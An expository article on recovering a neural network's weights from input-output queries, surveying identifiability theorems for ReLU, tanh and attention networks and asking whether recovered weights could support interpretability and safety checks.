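# Can Recovering a Neural Network's Weights Help Explain What It Has Learned?

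## What weight recovery is and why it might help interpretability

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these weights in many small steps until the network's outputs are good enough. Weight recovery means working out a trained network's weights from its answers to chosen inputs. Companies often let the public send inputs to a network while keeping its weights private, and much of the research on recovering them comes from computer security, where the worry is theft. A newer suggestion is that recovered weights could help people understand what a network has learned and check whether it is safe to use. Whether that works depends on which numbers the recovery returns and what people can do with a full set of weights.

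### A network with nine weights

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons and one output:

- neuron 1: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- neuron 2: h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- output: y = h₁ + h₂

Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is very common. Neuron 1 has input weights 1 and −1, neuron 2 has −1 and 1, and the output multiplies each neuron's value by 1. These six weights and the three biases, all zero here, are the network's nine parameters, which are also called weights in the broad sense.

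For the input (5, 3), neuron 1 gives 2, neuron 2 gives 0, and the network outputs 2. These values are activations, which change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. The network's function is its complete map from inputs to outputs, here the distance between the two numbers. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a direction in a layer (a weighted combination of neurons), responds to: neuron 1 responds to the first number being larger, and neuron 2 to the second being larger. Each neuron is also a mechanism, a small part of the computation with one identifiable role. An explanation of this network is that it adds the two possible gaps, one of which is always zero, to get the distance. This is shorter than the list of weights, correctly predicts the network's output, and shows how the network computes it.

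Someone with black-box access to this network can only send in pairs and read off y. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and activations. Weight recovery is an attempt to turn black-box access into white-box access.

In this small network, if we hold x₂ at 3 and raise x₁ from 0, the output falls by 1 per unit until x₁ reaches 3 and then rises by 1 per unit. The bend marks the point where one neuron switches off and the other switches on. Repeating the sweep for other values of x₂ shows that the bends lie along the line x₁ = x₂, which gives the ratio between each neuron's two input weights. The slopes on either side then give each input weight multiplied by the neuron's output weight. They do not give the two factors separately, because a neuron with input weights 2 and −2 and an output weight of 0.5 would produce the same outputs.

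### Three kinds of copy

That small ambiguity is one reason to be careful about what "copying a network" means. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts the possible goals by how demanding they are, and the differences between them matter a great deal for interpretability.

The least demanding goal is a copy that behaves like the original on most inputs. Suppose someone queries the toy network only with pairs in which the first number is larger. A single neuron computing max(0, x₁ − x₂) would match every answer they saw, but it would wrongly output zero whenever the second number was larger. Jagielski and colleagues divide this goal into accuracy, where the copy should get the task right, and fidelity, where it should agree with the original, including its mistakes, on some chosen range of inputs. Distillation, which trains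 a "student" network on the answers of a "teacher", normally aims at this sort of resemblance. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expand-and-Cluster* that the student is often smaller than the teacher and built differently. It isn't expected to match the teacher on every input.

The same thing happens with real networks. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 407,000 weights on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They then trained larger students to imitate the teacher's outputs on the same 60,000 images. The students' average squared error was about 0.0001 on those digits but about 5 on pictures of clothing, so testing them on digits alone would not have revealed the problem. The recovered weights were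 wrong too. The neurons that the researchers reconstructed from the students had an average cosine distance of about 0.7 from the teacher's, where 0 means pointing the same way and 1 means a right angle. The researchers guessed that 60,000 queries are too few to determine 407,000 weights.

A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every input, including inputs that nobody would normally send. According to Jagielski and colleagues, this is the most that queries alone can achieve. They show that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Experimenters therefore use an approximation. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two networks (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if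 their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of that set. They report the largest error in any single weight separately, which is sensible because one error can be small while the other is large.

The third goal is to recover the original weights. Queries can't recover the exact weights of a ReLU network, because some changes to the weights, called symmetries, don't affect the output. Reordering the neurons in a layer is one symmetry. Another is doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. So when researchers speak of recovering the original weights, they mean recovering them up to this kind of reordering and rescaling.

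Functionally equivalent networks can differ by much more than that, though. Here is a five-neuron network with the same function as the toy:

y = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

For the pair (3, 5), the five-neuron network gives 0 − 3 + 0 + 5 − 0 = 2, which is the correct distance, and it is correct for every other pair too. But none of its neurons responds to the second number being larger, and four of them respond to the sign of a single input, which no neuron in the original does. Someone who recovered this network would reproduce the function exactly but misunderstand how the original computes it. Martinelli and colleagues guard against this by looking for the smallest functionally equivalent network, which would rule out the five-neuron version here.

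### What interpretability researchers start with

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. It repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. The tests usually involve interfering with the network, for example by switching a component off and watching what happens to the output. Researchers normally know every weight from the start, because they trained the network themselves, work for the company that did, or downloaded a model whose weights are public.

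Recovering the weights is only a beginning, just as a programmer with a compiled file has every instruction the machine will execute but may still not know what the program is for. In sizable networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so we can't read off one feature per neuron as we can in the toy network. Two tools are designed to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction is one feature. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wider layer, with few neurons active at a time, that learns to do the same job as one of the model's own layers.

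Researchers fit both tools to activations. Sharkey and colleagues argue that although the weights implement a network's mechanisms, the field has mostly studied activations and paid little attention to how the weights produce them. This gives some reason to doubt that recovering weights will lead to understanding, since researchers who already have the weights have mostly not studied them.

The case for recovery is stronger where nobody outside the developer has the weights. Two models with identical behaviour may compute their answers in very different ways, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In practice, "identical behaviour" means identical on the tests that someone ran, so one model may rely on something that holds up in new situations and the other on a shortcut that fails. Telling them apart requires looking at their internals, which people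 who can only query a deployed model often cannot do. If two networks agreed on every possible input, they would also fail together, and the difference between them would matter only for understanding them or for what happens when someone modifies them.

### The claim

Most earlier work on weight recovery did not promise these benefits for interpretability. Rolnick and Körding (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, listed implications for proprietary networks, confidential training data and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a network fail). Martinelli and colleagues gave model theft as one motive, along with the study of training and the hope of one day mapping circuits in the brain. Jagielski and colleagues came closest. They noted that someone with a functionally equivalent copy could check whether its internal representations reveal things about the input unrelated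 to the network's task, but they had an attacker in mind.

In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) recovered a network of more than 1.5 million weights with no weight off by more than 0.0001. They argue that reproducing a network's weights can give insight into how it trains, which minima are common, and how its subcomponents are related. (A minimum is a setting of the weights at which small changes no longer reduce the error, so training tends to settle there.) A person who uses somebody else's network for an important task has to trust the supplier that it does what it is supposed to do. With the weights, they suggest, users could assure themselves that the network is safe, and formal analysis of it would become possible.

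The paper contains no interpretability experiment. It measures how far the recovered weights are from the originals and whether the two networks classify images alike, but it reports no new finding from looking inside a recovered network. The claim may still be right, though some parts of it are more promising than others.

A researcher who wants to study how a network learns can train one and save the weights at every step, whereas recovery returns only the final weights. Recovery could, however, widen the sample to include networks that other people trained and have not released. Researchers might then learn whether the minima they find in laboratory networks also occur elsewhere. The sample would still be selective, because the method of Goldfeder and colleagues assumes that the network started from random weights with a known spread and was trained in the standard gradient-based way.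 It also requires knowing the exact architecture, meaning the number of neurons, their connections and their activation function. The architecture assumption may be the easiest to drop. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does without it for ReLU networks. The attack guesses a layer's width, runs part of the recovery, and uses what it observes to tell whether the guess was right.

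Interpretability researchers struggle to work out how a network's subcomponents relate to each other, even when they have all the weights. Recovering the weights would only put an outsider in the same position.

The safety argument seems stronger because it concerns people who actually lack the weights. But as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, the knowledge that lets a user inspect a network also lets an attacker design inputs that break it.

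### From queries to an explanation

For recovered weights to explain what a network has learned, four things have to be true:

1. A method can recover the weights from queries, for networks of a kind that people care about.
2. The weights it returns are the original ones, up to reordering and rescaling.
3. Those weights carry the features that the network learned.
4. A reader, human or machine, can get from the weights to an explanation.

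A developer who already has the weights gets the first two without recovering anything. Evidence on the other two can therefore come from any network whose weights are known, whether or not anyone had to recover them.

The third condition is met if the recovered weights are the originals, because running the network then reproduces every activation, including those that carry its features. It may not be met if recovery guarantees only the same function. Functionally equivalent networks need not represent their inputs alike, according to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), which separates the essential parts of a representation from auxiliary ones. Suppose we add two neurons to the toy network that both compute max(0, x₁ + x₂), with output weights of 1 and −1. They cancel on every input, so the network now has a feature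 for the sum of its inputs that no query can reveal. Missing this feature matters to a researcher who wants to know what training put into the network, though not to a user who cares only about outputs.

The fourth condition is harder to pin down, because "explanation" can mean many things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks six claims about a feature from weakest to strongest. The weakest is that the network's activations contain some information about the feature. A stronger claim is that researchers have identified the feature's direction, and a still stronger one is that they have shown that changing it changes the network's behaviour in the expected way. The strongest is that an account in terms of features correctly predicts what the network would do under changes that were not used to build the account. Finding a direction does not by itself show how the network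 uses it. Having every weight does not guarantee a correct explanation either. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave a language model all the weights of some small image classifiers. The model's local arithmetic was accurate, but it often misread what the networks had learned.

The safety argument requires less, because many of the properties that users care about concern only a network's outputs. Verification means establishing that a stated property of a network holds, either by proof or by a test with a known error rate. For example, "the output is above zero whenever the two inputs differ" is true of both the toy network and the five-neuron version. A proof about either one applies to both, so nobody needs the original weights or an explanation of them. A copy that is right on only most inputs is not enough. The one-neuron copy matched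 every answer its maker saw, but it outputs zero whenever the second number is larger, so checking it would give the wrong result for the original.

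## Theorems on whether a network's function determines its weights

Someone who could query a network on every possible input with perfect precision would know its function completely. Whether they could then work out the weights depends on the activation function, the network's shape and the weights themselves.

### Changes that no query can detect

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its output weight by the same number, leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged. For example, a neuron with input weights 1 and −1, a bias of 2 and an output weight of 6 can be rescaled by 3 to have input weights 3 and −3, a bias of 6 and an output weight of 2. For the input (5, 4), the original neuron contributes 6 × max(0, 5 − 4 + 2) = 18, and the rescaled one contributes 2 × max(0, 15 − 12 + 6) = 18. Any positive factor works because multiplying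 ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A negative factor does not work because it would switch the neuron on where it used to be off.

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is a smooth activation function that rises from −1 to 1. Doubling its input does not double its output, so tanh networks lack the scaling symmetry. But tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so we can flip the sign of a neuron's bias and all its input and output weights without changing the network's function. For example, a neuron with input weights 0.5 and −2, a bias of 1 and an output weight of 3 contributes 3·tanh(2), or about 2.89, on the input (2, 0). The flipped neuron contributes the same amount, −3·tanh(−2).

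Reordering the neurons in a layer preserves the function of both ReLU and tanh networks. A layer of 128 neurons has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders, and in a tanh network each order comes with 2¹²⁸ choices of sign. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proved that, within a broad class of smooth transformations, only reordering and positive scaling preserve a ReLU network's function for every setting of its weights. Particular settings can have further symmetries, called hidden symmetries. Weights without hidden symmetries are identifiable, meaning that the function determines them up to reordering and scaling (or sign flips, for tanh).

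The two-neuron network that computes the distance between two numbers has identifiable weights. Its function bends along only one line, so both neurons must switch on or off along that line, with one active on each side, and the function's slopes determine the rest of the weights. The five-neuron network with the same function is not a counterexample, because identifiability only concerns networks of the same shape.

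### Tanh networks

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the weights of a tanh network with one hidden layer are identifiable if the network is minimal, meaning that no smaller network has the same function. A network is not minimal, for example, if two of its neurons have the same input weights and bias. If their output weights are 1 and 2, changing them to 0 and 3 leaves the function unchanged, and the first neuron can then be removed.

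Charles Fefferman extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1994. He showed that the function determines the number of layers and neurons as well as the weights, as long as the weights avoid certain coincidences, such as a bias of exactly zero. According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), later work traced all the redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture to the sign-flip identity. The paper also shows that ReLU networks are harder because some of their symmetries span at least three layers, so no list of changes to single layers can account for all of them.

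Roughly, the difference arises because a tanh neuron curves everywhere, while a ReLU neuron is straight except at one bend. If the rest of the network hides that bend, the output may not contain enough information to determine the neuron's weights.

### ReLU networks

The function of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, which meet where some neuron switches on or off. Rolnick and Körding define a neuron's boundary as the set of inputs at which it switches. If the network has two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer neuron is a straight line. The boundary of a second-layer neuron is a line that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary, and how sharply it bends depends on the weight connecting the two neurons.

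In 2020 they proved that these boundaries determine the architecture and the weights of every hidden layer, up to reordering and scaling. The proof requires that every boundary show up as a change of slope in the output and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross. Some networks that meet both conditions are still exceptions, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. An ordinary way for the crossing condition to fail is for a second-layer neuron to be on only where a certain first-layer neuron is off. A small change to the weight between them then has no effect on any output, so no method can recover that weight.

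Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that this theorem only rules out other networks that satisfy the same conditions. A network that violates them might still have the same function. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert had proved a stronger result in 2020 for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two neurons in each input and hidden layer. They found weights that are unique among all generic weights, those without exact coincidences such as two contributions that cancel. Nearly all weights are generic, but the result leaves open whether some non-generic weights give the same function.

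Grillo and Montúfar close that gap and drop the restriction on widths by proving that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are all at least two wide has a nonempty open set of identifiable weights, with no restriction on the competing networks. "Open" means that, starting from any weights in the set, we can change all of them slightly and stay in it.

The proof relies on the points where boundaries from two different layers cross. There, the later neuron's boundary bends and the earlier neuron's goes straight on, so we can tell from the function which neuron comes first. Grillo and Montúfar show that, for generic weights, this ordering depends only on the function. If one generic network satisfies a slightly stronger version of Rolnick and Körding's conditions, then every generic network of the same shape with the same function also satisfies them and has the same weights.

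They then show that such networks exist in every shape by building one layer at a time. Inside a chosen region, the boundaries of a layer's neurons lie side by side without touching, and the neurons are oriented so that at least one is on at every point. The next layer's boundaries cross all of these. Since every layer always has a neuron on, every crossing remains visible in the output, and small changes to the weights don't spoil the arrangement. Finally, Grillo and Montúfar pick a smaller open set that avoids the special weights. This is possible because those weights have fewer degrees of freedom, so the functions they produce can't fill the whole open set.

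*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) gave an earlier construction that required every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input. This excludes many image classifiers, which have hundreds of inputs and often fewer neurons per layer. The new theorem covers them, but not networks with a one-neuron layer before the output. Such a layer maps every input to a point on a line, so the boundaries of later neurons can't cross. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable weights.

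### Counting what the function determines

The theorem also determines the functional dimension of these architectures, which is the number of independent ways to change the function by changing the weights slightly. To calculate it, we choose weights and a list of inputs, nudge each weight in turn, and record the resulting changes in the outputs as a column of numbers. The functional dimension is the largest number of independent columns (none a combination of the others) that any choice of weights and inputs can produce.

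Multiplying a hidden neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the function, so each hidden neuron makes one column redundant. The functional dimension therefore can't exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Grillo and Montúfar show that it reaches this limit whenever the input and hidden layers are all at least two neurons wide.

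A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters, so its functional dimension is 9 − 2 = 7. If we scale each hidden neuron so that its pair of input weights has length 1, three numbers describe the neuron: the angle of its boundary line, the line's position and the output weight. The two neurons account for six numbers, and the output bias is the seventh.

A digit classifier with 784 pixels, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 parameters. Scaling removes one degree of freedom for each hidden neuron, only about one in 800, which leaves a functional dimension of 101,642.

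The count assumes that the network returns its ten raw scores. Many classifiers instead convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that adding the same vector to the weights of every output then leaves the result unchanged. Adding the same number to every output bias also has no effect, so the count for this classifier falls by another 129, to 101,513.

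### Where identifiability fails

An open set can be very small, so Grillo and Montúfar's theorem does not imply that most weights are identifiable. They list the size of the identifiable set as an open problem. In the same paper, they construct open sets of weights that are *not* identifiable, even though the networks are minimal. Such sets exist in every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer.

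Their construction uses neurons that are always on. Let u and v be the values of two neurons in one layer, which are never negative, and suppose the next layer contains these two:

- p = max(0, 2u + v + 1)
- q = max(0, u + 3v + 1)

Neither p nor q ever switches off, so ReLU has no effect on them. Suppose one output uses p and another uses q. We can replace p with p′ = max(0, 3u + 4v + 2), which always equals p + q, and have the first output use p′ − q instead. The outputs don't change, but p′ responds to a different mixture of u and v than p did. Infinitely many other mixtures would also work. We can't delete either neuron, because the two outputs depend on different mixtures.

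This weakens the safeguard that Martinelli and colleagues use, which is to look for the smallest network that computes the same function. Sussmann's theorem justifies that choice for tanh networks with one hidden layer, but in deeper ReLU networks even the smallest such network may have the wrong weights.

A second kind of failure involves a bend that never reaches the output. Consider a network with two hidden layers:

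- first layer: a = max(0, x₁) and b = max(0, x₂)
- second layer: z₁ = max(0, b − a − 1) and z₂ = max(0, b − 2a − 3)
- output: y = z₁ + z₂

Neuron b switches on when x₂ passes 0, but neither second-layer neuron can switch on until x₂ passes 1. By then b equals x₂, so we can change b to max(0, x₂ + 1) and lower the two second-layer biases to −2 and −4 to compensate. Both versions give the same output on every input. On (1, 6), for example, both give 4 + 1 = 5. Someone reading the second set of weights would be wrong about when b responds in the original network. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) discovered this symmetry and give the range of possible shifts in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*. In this example, b could have any bias from −1 upwards.

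They also worked out exactly when identifiability fails in networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. Apart from rare coincidences, it depends only on the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. There are three ways to fail:

1. Some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
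2. Some second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off.
3. Every second-layer neuron gives a positive weight to the same first-layer neuron, and all the other weights and biases in the layer are negative, as in the example above.

With two neurons in each hidden layer, the second layer has four weights and two biases, which makes 64 possible sign patterns. Thirty of these patterns make the weights unidentifiable, so about 53% of randomly chosen weights are identifiable. The identifiable share is much higher in wider layers, because more signs must agree for the weights to be unidentifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues derive bounds that put the share between 99.0% and 99.5% with ten neurons in each hidden layer.

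Depth, by contrast, seems to make it less likely that a network's function determines its weights. Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often networks with random starting weights have no hidden symmetries. Their experiments suggest that this probability falls towards 0 as networks get deeper, and rises towards 1 as the layers and the input get wider. A deep network can also fail to be identifiable even when each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed an example with three hidden layers.

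Earlier work that Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite showed that all generic weights are identifiable in networks with a single hidden layer, such as the digit classifier above. For deeper networks, the percentages describe weights chosen at random. Training may well favour weights that are more or less identifiable than these, so each trained network needs to be checked separately.

### Attention

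Most modern language models are transformers, which alternate layers like these with attention layers. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between positions in a text. A head multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. It then multiplies a query and a key entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, which controls how much information moves from the key's position to the query's.

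Suppose the query is (q₁, q₂) and the key is (k₁, k₂), so that the score is q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. If we change the query to (q₁, q₁ + q₂) and the key to (k₁ − k₂, k₂), the score becomes q₁(k₁ − k₂) + (q₁ + q₂)k₂, which equals the original. This change mixes the two coordinates rather than just reordering or rescaling them. We can't normally do that with ReLU neurons, because ReLU acts on each one separately. In general, as Zhao and colleagues explain, we can apply any invertible matrix to the queries if we apply a matching one to the keys to undo it. The scores stay the same because they depend only on the product of the query and key matrices.

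The head also multiplies each position's vector by a value matrix, takes a weighted average across positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. No activation function comes between the value and output matrices, so again the head's output depends only on their product. Reordering the heads doesn't change the network's function either.

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) finds that attention scores leave D² numbers undetermined in a head's query and key matrices, where D is the length of the query. For example, if a model's vectors have 768 entries and its queries have 64, the two matrices contain 98,304 numbers, and the scores leave 4,096 of them undetermined, or about 4%. If the queries were as long as the model's vectors, half of the numbers would be undetermined. By comparison, scaling a ReLU neuron leaves one number undetermined, however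 many weights the neuron has.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that a single attention layer's function determines its query-key and value-output products, up to the order of the heads. The proof assumes that the matrices have full rank (as many independent columns as their shape allows) and that no two heads have the same query-key product. The result also covers grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Sharing leaves fewer ways to change the weights without changing the function, because every head in the group has to use the same invertible matrix.

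Much less is known about whole transformers. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes identifiability as an open problem for deep networks of ordinary, non-linear attention layers, even without the skip connections and normalisation that real transformers use.

### What "exact" can mean for a recovered network

Before comparing recovered weights with the originals, researchers have to remove the differences that no query could detect. Rolnick and Körding scaled each neuron's weights to length 1 and allowed for reordering before measuring error. Similarly, researchers can choose a sign for each neuron in a tanh network, and compare the products of an attention head's matrices instead of the separate matrices. If the weights are identifiable, an exact recovery matches the original after this step. Otherwise, even a perfect method can only return one of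 the many sets of weights that produce the same function.

Exactness also depends on which inputs the network accepts. Most of these theorems assume that we know the function everywhere, including on images with negative pixel values. If a service accepts only pixel values of zero or more, a first-layer neuron with positive weights and a positive bias never switches off, which creates the same ambiguity as with p and q above. Grillo and Montúfar leave open the question of what a finite list of outputs determines.

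Someone who has recovered a functionally equivalent copy of a network can sometimes tell whether it has the original weights without seeing those weights. If the copy's weights are identifiable, every network with the same shape and function, including the original, has the same weights up to reordering and scaling. For the networks with two hidden layers that Gegenfurtner and colleagues studied, checking the signs in the copy's second layer is enough, barring coincidences.

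## Theorems on which hidden features the function determines

When a network's weights are not identifiable, its function may still determine some of its features and leave others open.

### A feature that no query can reveal

Suppose a network has one neuron and computes y = max(0, x₁ + x₂). A second network has the same neuron plus two copies of another, with output weights of 3 and −3:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂)

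The two copies cancel on every input, so no one can tell the networks apart by querying them, but only the second network has a feature for the first number being larger. An outsider who knew that the second network had three neurons could work out that it had more than it needed, but not what the extra neurons responded to.

The extra feature also changes how similarly the network represents different inputs. The one-neuron network represents the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) identically, with an activation of 2 for both. In the larger network, their activations are (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 0), which are 55 degrees apart. If we multiply the copies' input weights by 10 and divide their output weights by 10, the activations become (2, 20, 20) and (2, 0, 0), which are 86 degrees apart. The output is still 2 for both inputs.

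### Essential and auxiliary features

Marvin Theiss and colleagues generalise this example in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They prove that all the known symmetries of networks with one hidden layer act on hidden features through three operations and their reverses. The example above used all three operations: addition brings in a new feature, duplication gives the same feature to several neurons, and scaling multiplies a feature by a constant.

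To find out which features survive these operations, Theiss and colleagues sort neurons into classes. Two ReLU neurons are in the same class if they switch on or off at the same boundary, even if they are active on opposite sides of it. For each neuron, they multiply the output weight by the length of the vector of its input weights and bias. The sum of these products over a class is its aggregate readout. A class is essential if this sum is not zero, and features from any other class are auxiliary.

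In the three-neuron network, the vector (1, 1, 0) has length √2, so the class of x₁ + x₂ has an aggregate readout of about 1.41 and is essential. The class of x₁ − x₂ has an aggregate readout of 3√2 − 3√2 = 0, so its feature is auxiliary. Rescaling the copies doesn't affect this.

The aggregate readout measures how sharply a class bends the network's function along its boundary. If it is zero, there is no bend for a query to find. Two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the same function must bend in the same places by the same amounts, so they have the same essential classes. Theiss and colleagues do not claim, though, that their symmetries connect every pair of networks with the same function.

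An essential class can still contain different features. In the two-neuron network that computes the distance between two numbers, one neuron is active when the first number is larger and the other when the second is larger, yet both belong to the same class. The five-neuron network with the same function has only the first of these features, with twice the output weight, and its other four neurons are auxiliary. The function therefore determines that some neuron switches at x₁ = x₂, but not on which side it is active. The result for tanh networks is stronger because, under these symmetries, every feature of the smallest version reappears in all the others, up to scaling.

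### Identical functions with unrelated representations

Researchers often compare networks using a representational similarity matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. To calculate an entry, they multiply the two inputs' hidden activations neuron by neuron and add the products. Theiss and colleagues show that this matrix is the sum of an essential part and an auxiliary part.

They demonstrated the consequences on XOR, a task in which the network classifies two inputs, each 1 or −1, by whether their signs differ. They trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks from random starting weights, and 296 reached a negligible error. Their solutions were of six types, which form two families. In one family the hidden neurons respond to the difference between the inputs, and in the other to their sum. The similarity matrices of networks from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

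Those networks solve the same task, but their functions differ away from the four training points. To hold the function fixed, Theiss and colleagues took one solution, added a neuron from the opposite family with an output weight of zero, then duplicated this neuron and scaled up both copies. The new network computed exactly the same function, but its similarity matrix was nearly uncorrelated with the original one. They also found networks with different functions but highly correlated similarity matrices.

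The researchers put the auxiliary features in by hand, so the demonstration shows what is possible, not how often training produces it. But the range of possibilities is very broad. For representations of 100 images with 784 pixels each, none an exact mixture of the others, Theiss and colleagues' bound implies that 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to make the similarity matrix correlate almost perfectly with any other matrix we choose, without changing the function.

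### Choosing the smallest weights

Theiss and colleagues also propose choosing, from all the networks with a given function, one whose squared weights and biases have the smallest sum. The one-neuron network above has a sum of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while the three-neuron version has 25, so this rule discards the cancelling pair. Rescaling the remaining neuron lowers the sum to its minimum of 2√2, or about 2.83. The two-neuron distance network also has a smaller sum than the five-neuron version, 6 compared with 14.

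They prove that minimum-norm networks have no auxiliary part in their similarity matrices, and that each essential class contributes to these matrices in proportion to the size of its aggregate readout. A feature's weight in the representation then reflects how much the function depends on it. The proof requires that the essential classes can produce the whole function by themselves. The function y = x₁, for example, fails this condition because it has no bends and therefore no essential classes.

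Even when that condition holds, the answer may not be unique. The "tent" function rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Here are two networks that compute it:

- max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)
- max(0, −x − 1) − 2·max(0, −x) + max(0, 1 − x)

At x = 3, every neuron in the first network is on and every neuron in the second is off. After rescaling, both reach the same minimum norm, so the rule doesn't distinguish them. Theiss and colleagues give a condition that rules out such ties, and all six types of XOR solution satisfy it.

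### Does training choose the smallest weights?

Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This should gradually remove a cancelling pair. The two copies always have the same activation, so the updates that reduce the network's error move both output weights in the same direction. These updates can't keep one weight at 3 and the other at −3 while weight decay shrinks both. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay alone multiplies a weight by 0.9999 at each step. About 37% of the weight is left after 10,000 steps, and less than 0.01% after 100,000.

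That is a good reason to expect unused features to fade, but the theorem requires the exact minimum. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) explains that in plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared weights. If training found the best possible trade-off between error and penalty, the network would have the smallest weights for its function, because otherwise we could lower the penalty without changing the error.

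The equivalence does not hold for Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), developers of large networks usually use "decoupled" weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the step that reduces the error. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the weights then settling at a size where growth from training steps balances shrinkage from decay. That size need not be the minimum. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) reports an argument that when a language model sees its training data only once, weight decay matters mostly because it raises the effective step size and keeps the arithmetic stable.

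There is some evidence that small norms matter in practice. Networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, which researchers call grokking. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* mentions one proposed explanation, which is that weight decay keeps moving the network towards smaller-norm weights that fit the data equally well. The minimum-norm assumption seems reasonable for a small network trained for a long time with an explicit penalty, but much less so for a large language model. An outsider also may not know how a network was trained.

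### The final layer of a language model

For the last hidden layer, there is a result that doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A language model turns its final hidden state, a list of d numbers, into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It does this by multiplying the state by a readout matrix. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give identical scores on every input. They prove that one fixed, invertible linear map turns the final states of one model into those of the other, under three conditions:

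1. Both models have final states of the same length, d.
2. The states vary in every direction as the input changes.
3. Both readout matrices have rank d, so the scores preserve everything in the state.

The proof relies on the scores preserving the whole state, which lets us calculate the state from the scores. We can take a state from model A, convert it into scores, and undo model B's readout to get B's state. The earlier layers of the two models can be completely different. If the readouts include biases, the map may also add a constant to each state.

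Suppose A's state is (p, q) and B's is (p + q, q). B's first neuron is the sum of A's two neurons, so a claim about what a single neuron responds to may be true of one model but not the other. Angles between states can also differ. But every linear probe on A, meaning a weighted sum of activations that researchers train to predict some property, has an exact equivalent on B. For example, the probe p is the first neuron in A and the first neuron minus the second in B.

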